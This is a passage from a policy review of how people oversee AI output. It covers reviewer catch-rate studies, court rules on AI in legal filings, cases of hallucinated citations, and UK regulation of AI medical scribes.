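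The point about the valve is hard to rebut, because an experiment in which the automation never fails can't refute a claim about what happens when it does. But the point doesn't show that the 2014 result applies to experts doing complex work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this is still an open question.

The question is even less settled for generative AI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that these tools automate all four stages at once, from acquiring information to specifying an action, and that untrained people use them for any subject. The older experiments involved trained operators on limited tasks. A chatbot that finds the cases, explains them, recommends an argument and writes it up has moved from analysis to decision in a single answer, even if the lawyer asked only for research.

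### How AI output changes a person's judgment

Drawing the line for oversight at the final decision protects people's judgment only if the AI's earlier output doesn't impair it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) brings together ten datasets in which people made a choice with or without an AI's advice. The subjects included skin cancer, faked videos and the truth of news headlines, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. A person always made the final choice.

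The estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it 34% of the time. When they had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they gave up their answer 20% of the time. People usually kept their own answers, but losing one in five correct judgments in these disagreements is a lot for a tool that only gives advice.

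Someone who reads only a summary may not have a view of their own to defend, as those people did. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give an example from policing in which an AI summary of an incident report seems like a low-stakes convenience, but a supervisor then uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern (a worry that someone vulnerable is at risk). The stakes depend on who reads the summary later, which the officer who requested it may not know. They also warn that many small uses like this can change what a whole force knows, in ways that would be hard to audit.

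In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is good evidence that AI-written text can change people's opinions without being reliable. It is weaker evidence about summaries, because people don't ask summarizing tools to persuade.

An office can test its own summaries more directly by randomly assigning supervisors to read either the full report or the AI summary, then comparing their decisions. Suppose 30 of every 100 supervisors escalate after reading the report, but only 18 of every 100 do after reading the summary. The summary has then changed about 12 decisions in 100, and a search for false statements would not detect this if every sentence in the summary were true.

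### False statements and omissions

Williams notes that a lawyer can check errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated ruling, against a legal database, while errors of omission leave no trace in the text. Williams also reports that a New York judge named one kind of omission, ignoring controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

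As with invented references, reading alone may not expose an invented quotation. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. The fabrication became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That seems right for open-ended research, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant cases, but it is too strong for summaries. A summary's source is a text of known length, so a reviewer can compare the two, or check the summary against a list of things it should contain, such as the holding, the dissent and any passage that hurts the client. This takes reasonable effort, so a rule can require it. For research, a rule may have to require a second, independent search.

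Relins and Birks argue that this kind of review can't give an organization both the full productivity gain from general-purpose AI and meaningful oversight of it. Older AI tools in policing produced a score or a match, and an officer added context that the tool lacked. General-purpose AI produces the analysis itself, so a reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out independently. A reviewer who does that work loses the time the tool saved, but without it the review can't catch the tool's mistakes.

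This dilemma applies to a long assessment of someone's risk, where most of the work is weighing facts. It is less severe where checking the work takes less effort than producing it. A lawyer may need an afternoon to find a useful precedent, but only minutes to open the case and confirm what it holds. When people can easily check work claim by claim, they keep much of the benefit of automation. Judging whether the analysis considered everything it should have still takes a lot of effort, which a catch rate based only on altered facts will not reflect.

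### Three studies of people reviewing an AI agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people looked for mistakes in the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses websites and runs code for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could watch, redirect or correct it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was in the youth price, which the agent estimated six times because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington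 State, which only two people noticed. It made both errors during research, before there was any calculation or recommendation to review.

The second study showed participants finished answers and asked whether they were correct. It compared three ways of presenting the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. The third study added such a list to the agent's full log and compared this new interface with the log alone. The percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply these counts:

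| What participants saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart (second study) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links (second study) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Specification (second study) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |
| Full log (third study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 22 of 24 |
| Full log with specification (third study) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 24 of 24 |

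The second study used different tasks for each display, so the specification may have done better partly because its tasks were easier. The third study balanced the tasks, and participants caught errors at the same rate with both interfaces. The new interface cut the average time for errors that people caught from 271 to 230 seconds, and participants using it never rejected correct work, which occasionally happened with the log alone. It also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with ratings of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the log alone.

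In the second study, many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. In the third, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere in the work. The flowchart may have done worst because it drew attention to the sensible plan and away from how the agent carried it out.

A catch rate of about one half is only a rough guide for other workplaces. The estimate rests on 24 wrong answers, so the true rate could be from about 35% to 72%. The participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and a lawyer reading about familiar law might do better. But the participants knew that their job was to find errors, and at least half of the answers they saw in the last two studies were wrong. Someone approving mostly correct work at the end of a long day would probably catch fewer errors. The agent also ran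 on older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling an AI that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever of the two performed better alone. According to MIT Sloan, it drew on 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. It did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

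The same team's update covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and includes generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, not proof of cause.

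These averages combine speed, quality and accuracy across very different tasks, and few of the experiments resemble a lawyer checking a brief. The averages still undermine the assumption, common in rules about AI decisions, that requiring a person's approval can only help, though they don't show that review is pointless. Where the AI is the better judge, a reviewer helps mainly by stopping rare errors that are much worse than the ones the reviewer introduces.

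*AutoAnalysis* itself used a staged workflow in which AI agents searched for papers, screened them, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps, but they describe these samples as a sanity check, too small to establish how reliable each stage is. They also warn that errors at an early stage can affect every later stage.

Part of the disappointing average may come from how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the first meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants whether their answers were right. When the AI explained itself but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With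 both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, although the interval around that estimate includes zero and no study compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment.

Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback either, because the errors they miss usually go undiscovered. The office can provide it by planting errors and showing reviewers which ones they missed after each test. It can then test them again with new errors to see whether their catch rate has improved.

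### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. People often can't provide the required oversight, so the system's flaws remain, but the requirement still lets the agency reassure the public that the system is safe. When something goes wrong, the official who was supposed to catch it tends to get the blame, rather than those who chose the system. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

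Later work gives this argument some support. Williams found that New York's legal institutions lack evidence about how AI tools fail and prescribe training, checklists and careful review instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of listing and summarizing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

Green's criticism applies most strongly to human review that nobody has tested. He asks for evidence such as a measured catch rate, and some industries are moving toward requiring it. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose that drug companies treat human review as one of the workflow's controls, specify what the reviewer must do, and validate the review together with the rest of the system. Companies would first assess how risky the AI's task is as if nobody would review its output. The framework draws on interviews with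 18 experts and on four worked examples, so it shows how a company could do this but does not yet show that reviewers would catch more errors.

One way to improve review is to have people judge a case before they see what the AI concluded. Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated a version of this by combining judgments that people had already made. In their version, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This method was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22–49% of cases.

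When the AI was wrong, however, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The overall gain came from accepting the AI's correct judgments more often. On the average figures, that gain would disappear if accepting a wrong AI judgment did about three times as much harm as overruling a correct one. A hospital that wants the fewest total mistakes and a court that mainly fears invented legal citations could reasonably choose differently. The method also needs a question with a definite answer, so it suits deciding whether to escalate a report better than drafting a brief.

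Another improvement is to show the evidence beside each claim, which makes false statements easier to check but can also reassure people too easily. Some participants in the agent studies accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was on the screen, and one observed that citations lead a reviewer down the same path the agent took. The display should therefore also include what the agent looked for and failed to find, along with the assumptions it made, which helped some participants discover errors.

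The spacing of checks matters too. Li and colleagues give a formula for the largest number of steps that should pass between two checks:

**L\* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down**

Here p is the chance that a step is right if the earlier ones were, and τ is the lowest acceptable chance that every step since the last check is right. If p is 95% and τ is 50%, a check every 13 steps is enough. Raising τ to 90% means checking every two steps, which few offices have the staff to do.

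The time that review takes is a reason to limit caseload. In the third agent study, participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed almost half of the errors. At that pace, the junior lawyer with forty AI summaries to approve would need about two and a half hours without a break. The agent studies didn't vary the number of items, so they can't show how quickly attention declines. An office could run the planted-error test with ten summaries in a morning and again with forty, then set the limit below the number at which the catch rate drops.

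## Rules for lawyers and courts

Court rules on AI differ in what triggers a duty and in how much of a document someone must then check. One rule might apply only when AI drafted part of a brief, but then require the lawyer to verify every citation in it. Another might apply to any use of AI, but require the lawyer to check only the sentences that AI wrote. Courts also treat lawyers' arguments differently from witnesses' evidence, because witnesses, unlike lawyers, are supposed to use their own words.

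### England's line between administrative and substantive uses

In its consultation paper of February 2026, the Civil Justice Council limited its proposals to AI used for "substantive content" and excluded "administrative uses" such as spelling and formatting tools. The council treated court documents differently depending on whose words they contain. It proposed no new rule for statements of case (which set out a claim or defence) or skeleton arguments (the English equivalent of a brief) if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For witness statements prepared for trial, it proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence.

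The working group disagreed about legal research software. The paper listed two uses of such software that a declaration might cover, finding cases and generating arguments from them. But the group didn't have to decide whether research counts, because it proposed no declaration for the documents where legal research usually ends up. A lawyer who cites a fictitious case already faces penalties, from public criticism to referral to the police, whichever tool produced the citation.

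The final report of October 2026 kept this approach and, as Local Government Lawyer reported, rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools. The group also did not recommend making parties ask permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). A lawyer who uses AI on a skeleton argument must therefore answer for the accuracy of the finished document, whether they used it for research, drafting or editing.

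Under the final report, witnesses of fact make the declaration instead of the lawyer, and it extends to content that AI "influenced". The wider wording addresses a worry among respondents to the consultation that AI tools might reshape or embellish evidence. But Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers don't know what counts as influence, and that routine preparation and research might be included.

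Suppose a law firm has AI choose 50 emails out of 5,000 to show a witness before an interview. The witness then gives an honest account in their own words. The choice of emails may well have influenced what they remembered, but they probably don't know that AI made the choice. They could sign the declaration in good faith and still be wrong. A record of how the firm prepared the witness would be more useful here than the witness's signature.

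Two English criminal cases, which fall outside the council's civil remit, show why the judges care about influence as well as accuracy. According to *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026), a police officer in *R v Gibson* uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot, asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible" and told the tool that the goal was the highest sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had really said, so a search for invented facts might have found little wrong with it. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a trial in another case stopped after it emerged that the complainant had used AI-generated documents to prepare before giving evidence.

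Expert witnesses fall between the two groups, because an expert may properly rely on machine-produced material. The consultation paper cited a survey in which 20% of 525 experts had used AI in their role. It also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a US case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information. But it questioned whether experts should always have to disclose using AI for research or for extracting facts from a large set of documents. The final report recommends a declaration when AI has generated or influenced the substance of an expert's report, with enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. This can cover research, if the AI used for it influenced the substance of the report.

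Other rule-writers could copy the council's approach to one early stage of civil litigation, in which each side has to search its own files and hand over relevant documents. English courts have accepted software for this since a 2016 decision, *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*. The software can make the final selection without a person reading every document, but only after people have tested and validated it. In its consultation paper, the council saw no pressing need for a declaration, partly because it knew of no dispute that had required a court to intervene.

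By similar reasoning, the paper suggested allowing publicly available machine translation of witness statements if the party names the tool, because the other side has the foreign-language original and can check the translation against it.

### Rules that depend on drafting or editing

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has one of the stricter stage-based rules, Practice Note SC Gen 23. It keeps AI out of witness evidence and also covers written submissions, the Australian counterpart of a brief. If AI helped to prepare the submissions, their author must verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The note expressly permits AI for chronologies and for summaries of documents and transcripts. The check on submissions would therefore cover a fictitious case that came from AI research, but might not cover a wrong date from an AI chronology.

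The Federal Court of Canada's notice on AI, updated in May 2024, is more precise about editing. If a document contains AI-generated content, the party must declare this in the first paragraph. No declaration is necessary if AI only criticized or suggested changes to text that a person had written, and the person then considered the suggestions and made the changes by hand. The exemption depends on who enters the changes. Lawyers may paste in a rewritten page without reading it, but they have to read a suggested sentence to type it in.

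Judge Nina Wang of the federal district court in Colorado requires human review of AI-drafted text even if a person later rewrites it. Her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires a certificate with every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign it. If the drafters used AI, the signers must certify that a person reviewed all AI-drafted language for accuracy, "even if later edited by a human", and that every legal citation refers to a real authority.

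The order is less clear about research. Its opening sentence refers to AI used in "preparing" a filing, but the heading, the duty to review and the sample certificates refer to drafting. A lawyer who asked a chatbot for cases and then wrote the argument unaided could plausibly sign the sample sentence certifying that AI "was not used to draft this filing". On that reading, the order would not require the lawyer to check the chatbot's citations, though the lawyer's ordinary duties would.

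Oklahoma's rule handles editing better. When someone has used generative AI in drafting, the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a responsible person to verify any portion that AI "produced or modified". A lawyer who writes a paragraph and asks a chatbot to tighten it has to verify the paragraph again. But the lawyer has to remember which portions AI produced or changed, because the rule covers only those.

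At least one court has a rule on AI that treats legal research separately. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, the federal court for western North Carolina requires every brief to include a certificate that AI did not help prepare it. The 2024 order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis. The exception treats those services as safe enough to need no declaration, an assumption researchers have since tested. The order also requires someone to check every citation, so a false case from an exempt service should still be checked.

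### Rules that cover every citation

Florida has the clearest output-based rule. According to *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026), the state's Supreme Court amended the rule on May 28, 2026, to require lawyers to certify the existence and accuracy of all the legal authorities they cite. The amendment provides sanctions for false citations from AI, but the certificate covers every authority, so a lawyer doesn't need to know whether a case came from a chatbot, a colleague or an old memo to know that it must be checked.

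The municipal court in Thornton, Colorado, similarly expects every pleading to be accurate, well reasoned and grounded in the record (City of Thornton, 2026). It will reject a document that "appears to be generated by AI" and contains errors. A judge can apply this rule without proof of who used which tool, but might mistake a clumsy human draft for a machine's.

Connecticut's June 2026 rule has a different trigger from Florida's, although the two look similar. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a duty to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence "produced by" generative AI, with penalties that can end a case. The duty covers research as well as drafting, since a case list from a chatbot is also AI output. But it applies only to what AI produced, so a lawyer who doesn't know where a citation came from can't tell whether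 the rule applies to it.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has adopted a rule on human checks of court filings that takes effect in January 2027. Under its September 2026 proposal, anyone who prepared a document with AI would have to certify that a person had checked the authorities, quotations and legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Press coverage is less clear about whether the final rule also depends on AI use. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes mandatory review of filings "that use artificial intelligence", but also a certificate covering all cited authorities and quotations. Most likely, AI use still triggers the rule, and the check then covers the whole document.

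That combination has a practical advantage over Oklahoma's rule because the lawyer doesn't have to remember which citations AI supplied. If AI supplied three of the 30 citations in a brief, the lawyer must check all 30. But like every rule triggered by AI use, it fails if the lawyer who signs doesn't know that anyone used AI.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Filing a document | Certify that every cited legal authority exists and is accurate |
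| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Probably any use of AI in the filing | Certify that a person verified all authorities and quotations |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Filing, for the certificate; AI drafting, for the review | Review AI-drafted language and confirm that all legal citations are real |
| Connecticut | AI producing a citation, authority or piece of evidence | Verify that item independently |
| Oklahoma Rule 1.17 | AI use in drafting | Verify every portion that AI produced or modified |
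| Federal Court of Canada | AI-generated content in the document | Declare it in the first paragraph |

### The argument that existing duties are enough

Some lawyers and judges think courts need no separate rules for AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have support. A lawyer who signs a brief that relies on a fictitious case breaches that duty, whether the lawyer, a trainee or a chatbot invented the case.

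This view prevailed at the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court's proposed Rule 32.3, printed in The Texas Lawbook, would have required filers to certify that they had not used generative AI in drafting, or that a person had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. Coale and Jindal, in *Fifth Circuit’s Proposed Generative AI Rule*, objected that the proposal largely duplicated existing rules and might invite satellite litigation, meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. Lawyers could argue, for instance, about whether a word processor's suggested sentence counts as generated text. The court dropped the proposal in 2024. Law360 also reports that a federal judge, Gabriel Fuentes, withdrew an earlier AI order as slightly burdensome and no longer necessary.

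The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, gave the opposing view when the court published its proposal. Wolpert agreed that lawyers must already check their filings, but said that the court keeps receiving AI-generated material that nobody has checked properly. A duty can give courts sufficient grounds to punish lawyers and still fail to change how they work when they are tired and facing a deadline.

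Both arguments are partly right. Courts don't need a new rule to punish fictitious citations. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, reprimanded a lawyer in July 2026 for briefs full of them. But a new rule might add a reminder at the moment of filing and a task specific enough to carry out. "Confirm that each case exists" is easier to act on than "make a reasonable inquiry". A court could measure whether the reminder works by checking random samples of briefs filed before and after the rule took effect. Without that comparison, counting sanctions would reveal little, because a new rule may also make judges look harder for fictitious citations.

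### How false material entered five court documents

Court papers from 2025 show the stage at which several well-known errors began. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at one firm used several AI tools, including CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, to outline a brief, then sent the outline to colleagues at the other firm, who based the brief on it. According to the order by the special master, a retired judge appointed to handle disputes in the case, nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

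About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. After the special master questioned two citations, the lawyers removed them and filed a corrected version that still contained at least six AI-generated errors. The special master wrote of having been persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the authorities before looking them up. The firms had to pay about $31,000 in total.

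The errors entered during research and outlining, but appeared in a draft that other people had written. The special master criticized the first lawyer for passing on the outline without disclosing its source, which put the colleagues at risk. A provenance record would have warned them, but so would looking up the cases. After two citations turned out to be false, the lawyers had good reason to suspect all 27, but they corrected only the ones the special master had queried.

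Litigation work often passes between lawyers, and one who signs only after everyone else has finished has little time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and filed it. The brief cited authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had breached their professional duties, but imposed the $3,000 sanctions on only two, sparing the local lawyer, who had accepted responsibility.

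In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the use of AI began at a later stage. The lawyer told the court that he had drafted the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He did not read the final text before filing it. The Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. The lawyer said he had not known that the tool might add citations or quotations while editing.

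If that account is accurate, the false quotations entered the brief at the polishing stage, which many people would regard as harmless. The other AI tools did not catch them. Opposing lawyers have every incentive to find false quotations but may still miss them. In this case, they apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them, which is partly why the court declined to award them their legal costs.

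The third error came from formatting. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers' copyright case against the AI company, an Anthropic data scientist submitted an expert declaration. A lawyer for the company had found a real journal article to support a point in it and asked Claude, the company's own model, to format the citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyer explained to the court in her own declaration that her firm's manual citation check did not catch the mistake.

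Here the research was sound and someone did a final check. The link led to the right article, so a checker who only confirmed that it worked would have found nothing wrong. Because the article existed, the error misled the court less than a fictitious case would have. The magistrate judge still struck the part of the expert's testimony that relied on the citation, and said the problem damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

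Judges' offices had similar failures. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals later wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote to Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order from information on the public docket. Both judges said the draft went out before the usual review.

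| Document | Stage where AI was used | Check before it went out | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* brief | Research and outlining | Nobody checked the citations | The special master |
| *Noland* briefs | Editing | Other AI tools; the lawyer did not reread the text | The appeal court |
| *Concord* declaration | Formatting a citation | A manual citation check missed it | The opposing side |
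| Judge Neals's opinion | Research | The draft skipped the usual review | Lawyers in the case |
| Judge Wingate's order | Drafting | The draft skipped the usual review | Lawyers in the case |

Only one of the five incidents fits the usual picture, in which AI drafts the document. The incidents also provide less evidence than the planted-error experiments that end checks are weak, because in four of the incidents nobody had made the check. A rule that gets someone to open every cited source might have prevented most of the damage, and that person would not need to know where AI entered the workflow.

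None of the rules for filers applies to judges, but Judge Wingate's remedy was also output-based. A second law clerk now reviews each draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all the cited cases, so the judge who signs can see the check. A partner at a law firm could demand the same copies before signing a brief, although they prove only that the cases exist, and someone still has to read the relevant pages.

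### What the count of court cases can show

The best-known collection of such incidents is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher and data consultant. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material AI had made up, and it held more than 500 by November 2025. Charlotin classifies the errors as fabricated authorities, false quotations, misrepresented authorities and outdated law. Fabrications are the most common, and people without lawyers account for more than half of the cases.

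Henderson reports that, according to Charlotin, the number of new cases has fallen in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better language models. But the database's total has kept rising because it is cumulative. If a court system recorded 600 cases one year and 400 the next, the total would reach 1,000 even though new cases had dropped by a third. An article that quotes only the total will make the problem seem to be getting worse.

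The reported fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show that errors of every kind have fallen. A decision enters the database only after someone has noticed the error and a court has written about it, often months after the filing. The database therefore misses faulty pleadings that courts reject without a written decision. Judges may also write about the subject less as it becomes familiar.

The mix of errors may matter more than the number. It is easy to prove that a case is fictitious, because a search finds nothing. It is harder to spot a real case that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, because someone has to read the case and judge. If better models invent fewer cases but still misread some real ones, the number of errors recorded in the database would fall faster than the actual number. Omissions rarely enter the database.

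Charlotin's categories also describe the type of error, not the stage of work at which it entered. A false quotation may come from research, as in *Lacey*, or from editing, as in *Noland*. Most of the entries are fabricated authorities, so a rule-writer could reasonably conclude that briefs need a citation check, but couldn't tell from these figures whether research or drafting needs its own rule.

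### Error rates of legal research tools

Specialized research tools make mistakes often enough to weaken the case for exempting research. These tools search a database of real cases and give what they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. The design reduces invented cases, but the model can still misread a real one.

In the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford team led by Varun Magesh wrote more than 200 legal questions to test the main AI legal research products. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. The specialized tools did better than GPT-4, but still hallucinated far too often for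 lawyers to rely on their answers unread. Some of the questions contained false premises or tested known weaknesses, so error rates in everyday use may have been lower.

In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI published a later test that compared three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without AI. On about 200 questions, the AI products were accurate roughly 80% of the time and the lawyers 71%. ChatGPT matched the specialized products on accuracy but did worse at citing suitable authorities. The providers of the largest research services did not take part, so the results can't show whether Westlaw and Lexis had improved since the Stanford study.

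The two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Models have also improved much since both tests, and today's error rates are probably lower. The comparison with lawyers still matters for rule-writing, because if people working alone also get more than a quarter of research questions wrong, a rule that requires checks only on AI research misses a large source of errors. People rarely invent cases, but they do misread them and rely on outdated law, and checking every citation covers those errors too.

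In the Stanford study, a tool could cite a genuine case and still give a wrong answer. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists would pass that error on to the court. Florida's certificate covers accuracy as well as existence, but a court that wants lawyers to confirm that each case supports the point it is cited for should say so explicitly. The New South Wales practice note comes closer by requiring that each citation be relevant.

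### Whether research, editing and formatting should be exempt

Exempting lawyers from declaring AI use is much easier to defend than exempting them from checking. In *Noland*, the court would have learned almost nothing about the 21 false quotations from a declaration that the lawyer had used AI to improve the prose, but opening the cited cases would have exposed them. The English approach to advocacy is right in principle because it drops the declaration and keeps the lawyer responsible for every word. It would be stronger if the planned practice direction, which is due to clarify what lawyers must verify, also set out the steps for doing so.

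Research is the hardest of the three to exempt from checking. The false citations in *Lacey* and the withdrawn New Jersey opinion both began with AI research, and the tests found frequent errors even in products built for lawyers. A rule that covers only AI-written text would also miss a fictitious case that a lawyer copied from a chatbot's answer into a brief the lawyer wrote.

If an exemption for editing and formatting depends on what the tool did to the text, somebody has to look at the text before applying it. The Civil Justice Council's definition of administrative use excludes any tool that generates substantive content, so the polishing in *Noland* would not have qualified. But the lawyer believed that he was only improving the prose. He could have learned otherwise only by reading the result, which an exemption from checking would have excused him from doing. The same applies to the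 citation in *Concord*.

The Canadian notice suggests a workable answer. Editing can be exempt if a person sees each proposed change and either makes it by hand or accepts it individually in tracked changes. If a tool returns a whole rewritten page, the author should compare it with the original, which software can do in a few seconds, and verify every new fact, quotation and citation. The formatting exemption can safely cover margins, fonts and numbering, because changing them doesn't alter words. It should not cover a tool that writes out a citation, even from a correct link.

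Five detected incidents can't show how often each stage goes wrong. Formatting errors like the one in *Concord* may be very rare. But a lawyer filing a brief has to consult the cited sources anyway, so including these stages in a single check adds little work. The check should cover academic articles and the evidence in the case as well as legal authorities. Florida's certificate covers only legal authorities, so it would not cover the source in *Concord*, which was a statistics journal.

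Witness evidence needs a separate rule against AI rephrasing, because checking a statement for accuracy doesn't preserve the witness's own words. Spelling correction and transcription can stay exempt if the witness reads the result and a recording is kept, so that a court can compare the statement with what the witness said.

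## Rules for medicine

Rules for AI in medicine divide the work into stages, much as court rules do. Separate rules cover recording the appointment, advising the doctor, writing to the patient, and deciding what care to give or pay for. An error in a medical record can spread further than one in a brief, which goes to one court. Other clinicians, billing staff and the patient's insurer may all use the note from a single appointment, sometimes years later and without having met the patient.

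### The line between transcribing and summarizing

An AI scribe is software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. Under April 2025 guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS), a scribe that only produced a transcript was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarize "likely would qualify as a medical device", according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). If a scribe does qualify, its maker has to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator.

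In July 2026, that regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), changed which software it counts as a medical device. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only summarizes a conversation for a clinician to review is not a device. The same goes for software that sorts the summary into a medication list, suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, or drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to order tests without a clinician's confirmation.

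Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its maker's stated purpose, including claims made in advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two AI scribes that only summarize conversations. Only one is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A hospital therefore can't tell from the legal classification which scribe writes better summaries.

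The Royal College of Physicians, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, objected that a scribe has to judge what is important enough to include in a summary, and that this judgment can influence a doctor's decisions. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, similarly distinguishes producing a transcript, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from turning it into a record, which means deciding what can safely be left out. The BMJ, in *AI scribes*, also reported experts' concern that the tools discard sound they classify as inessential before transcribing it. A doctor who compared the summary with the transcript wouldn't notice that loss.

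The college is right that summarizing involves judgment, but the old rule gave patients less protection than the term "medical device" suggests. To join the NHS's supplier list, a company needed only Class I registration. That is the lowest class, and outside certification is required only from the next class up. Suppliers must still meet a separate NHS safety standard, whether or not their product is a medical device. The main loss is probably the maker's duty to report incidents, which would have helped investigators trace harm back to a scribe. England's health safety investigator had launched an investigation by August 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

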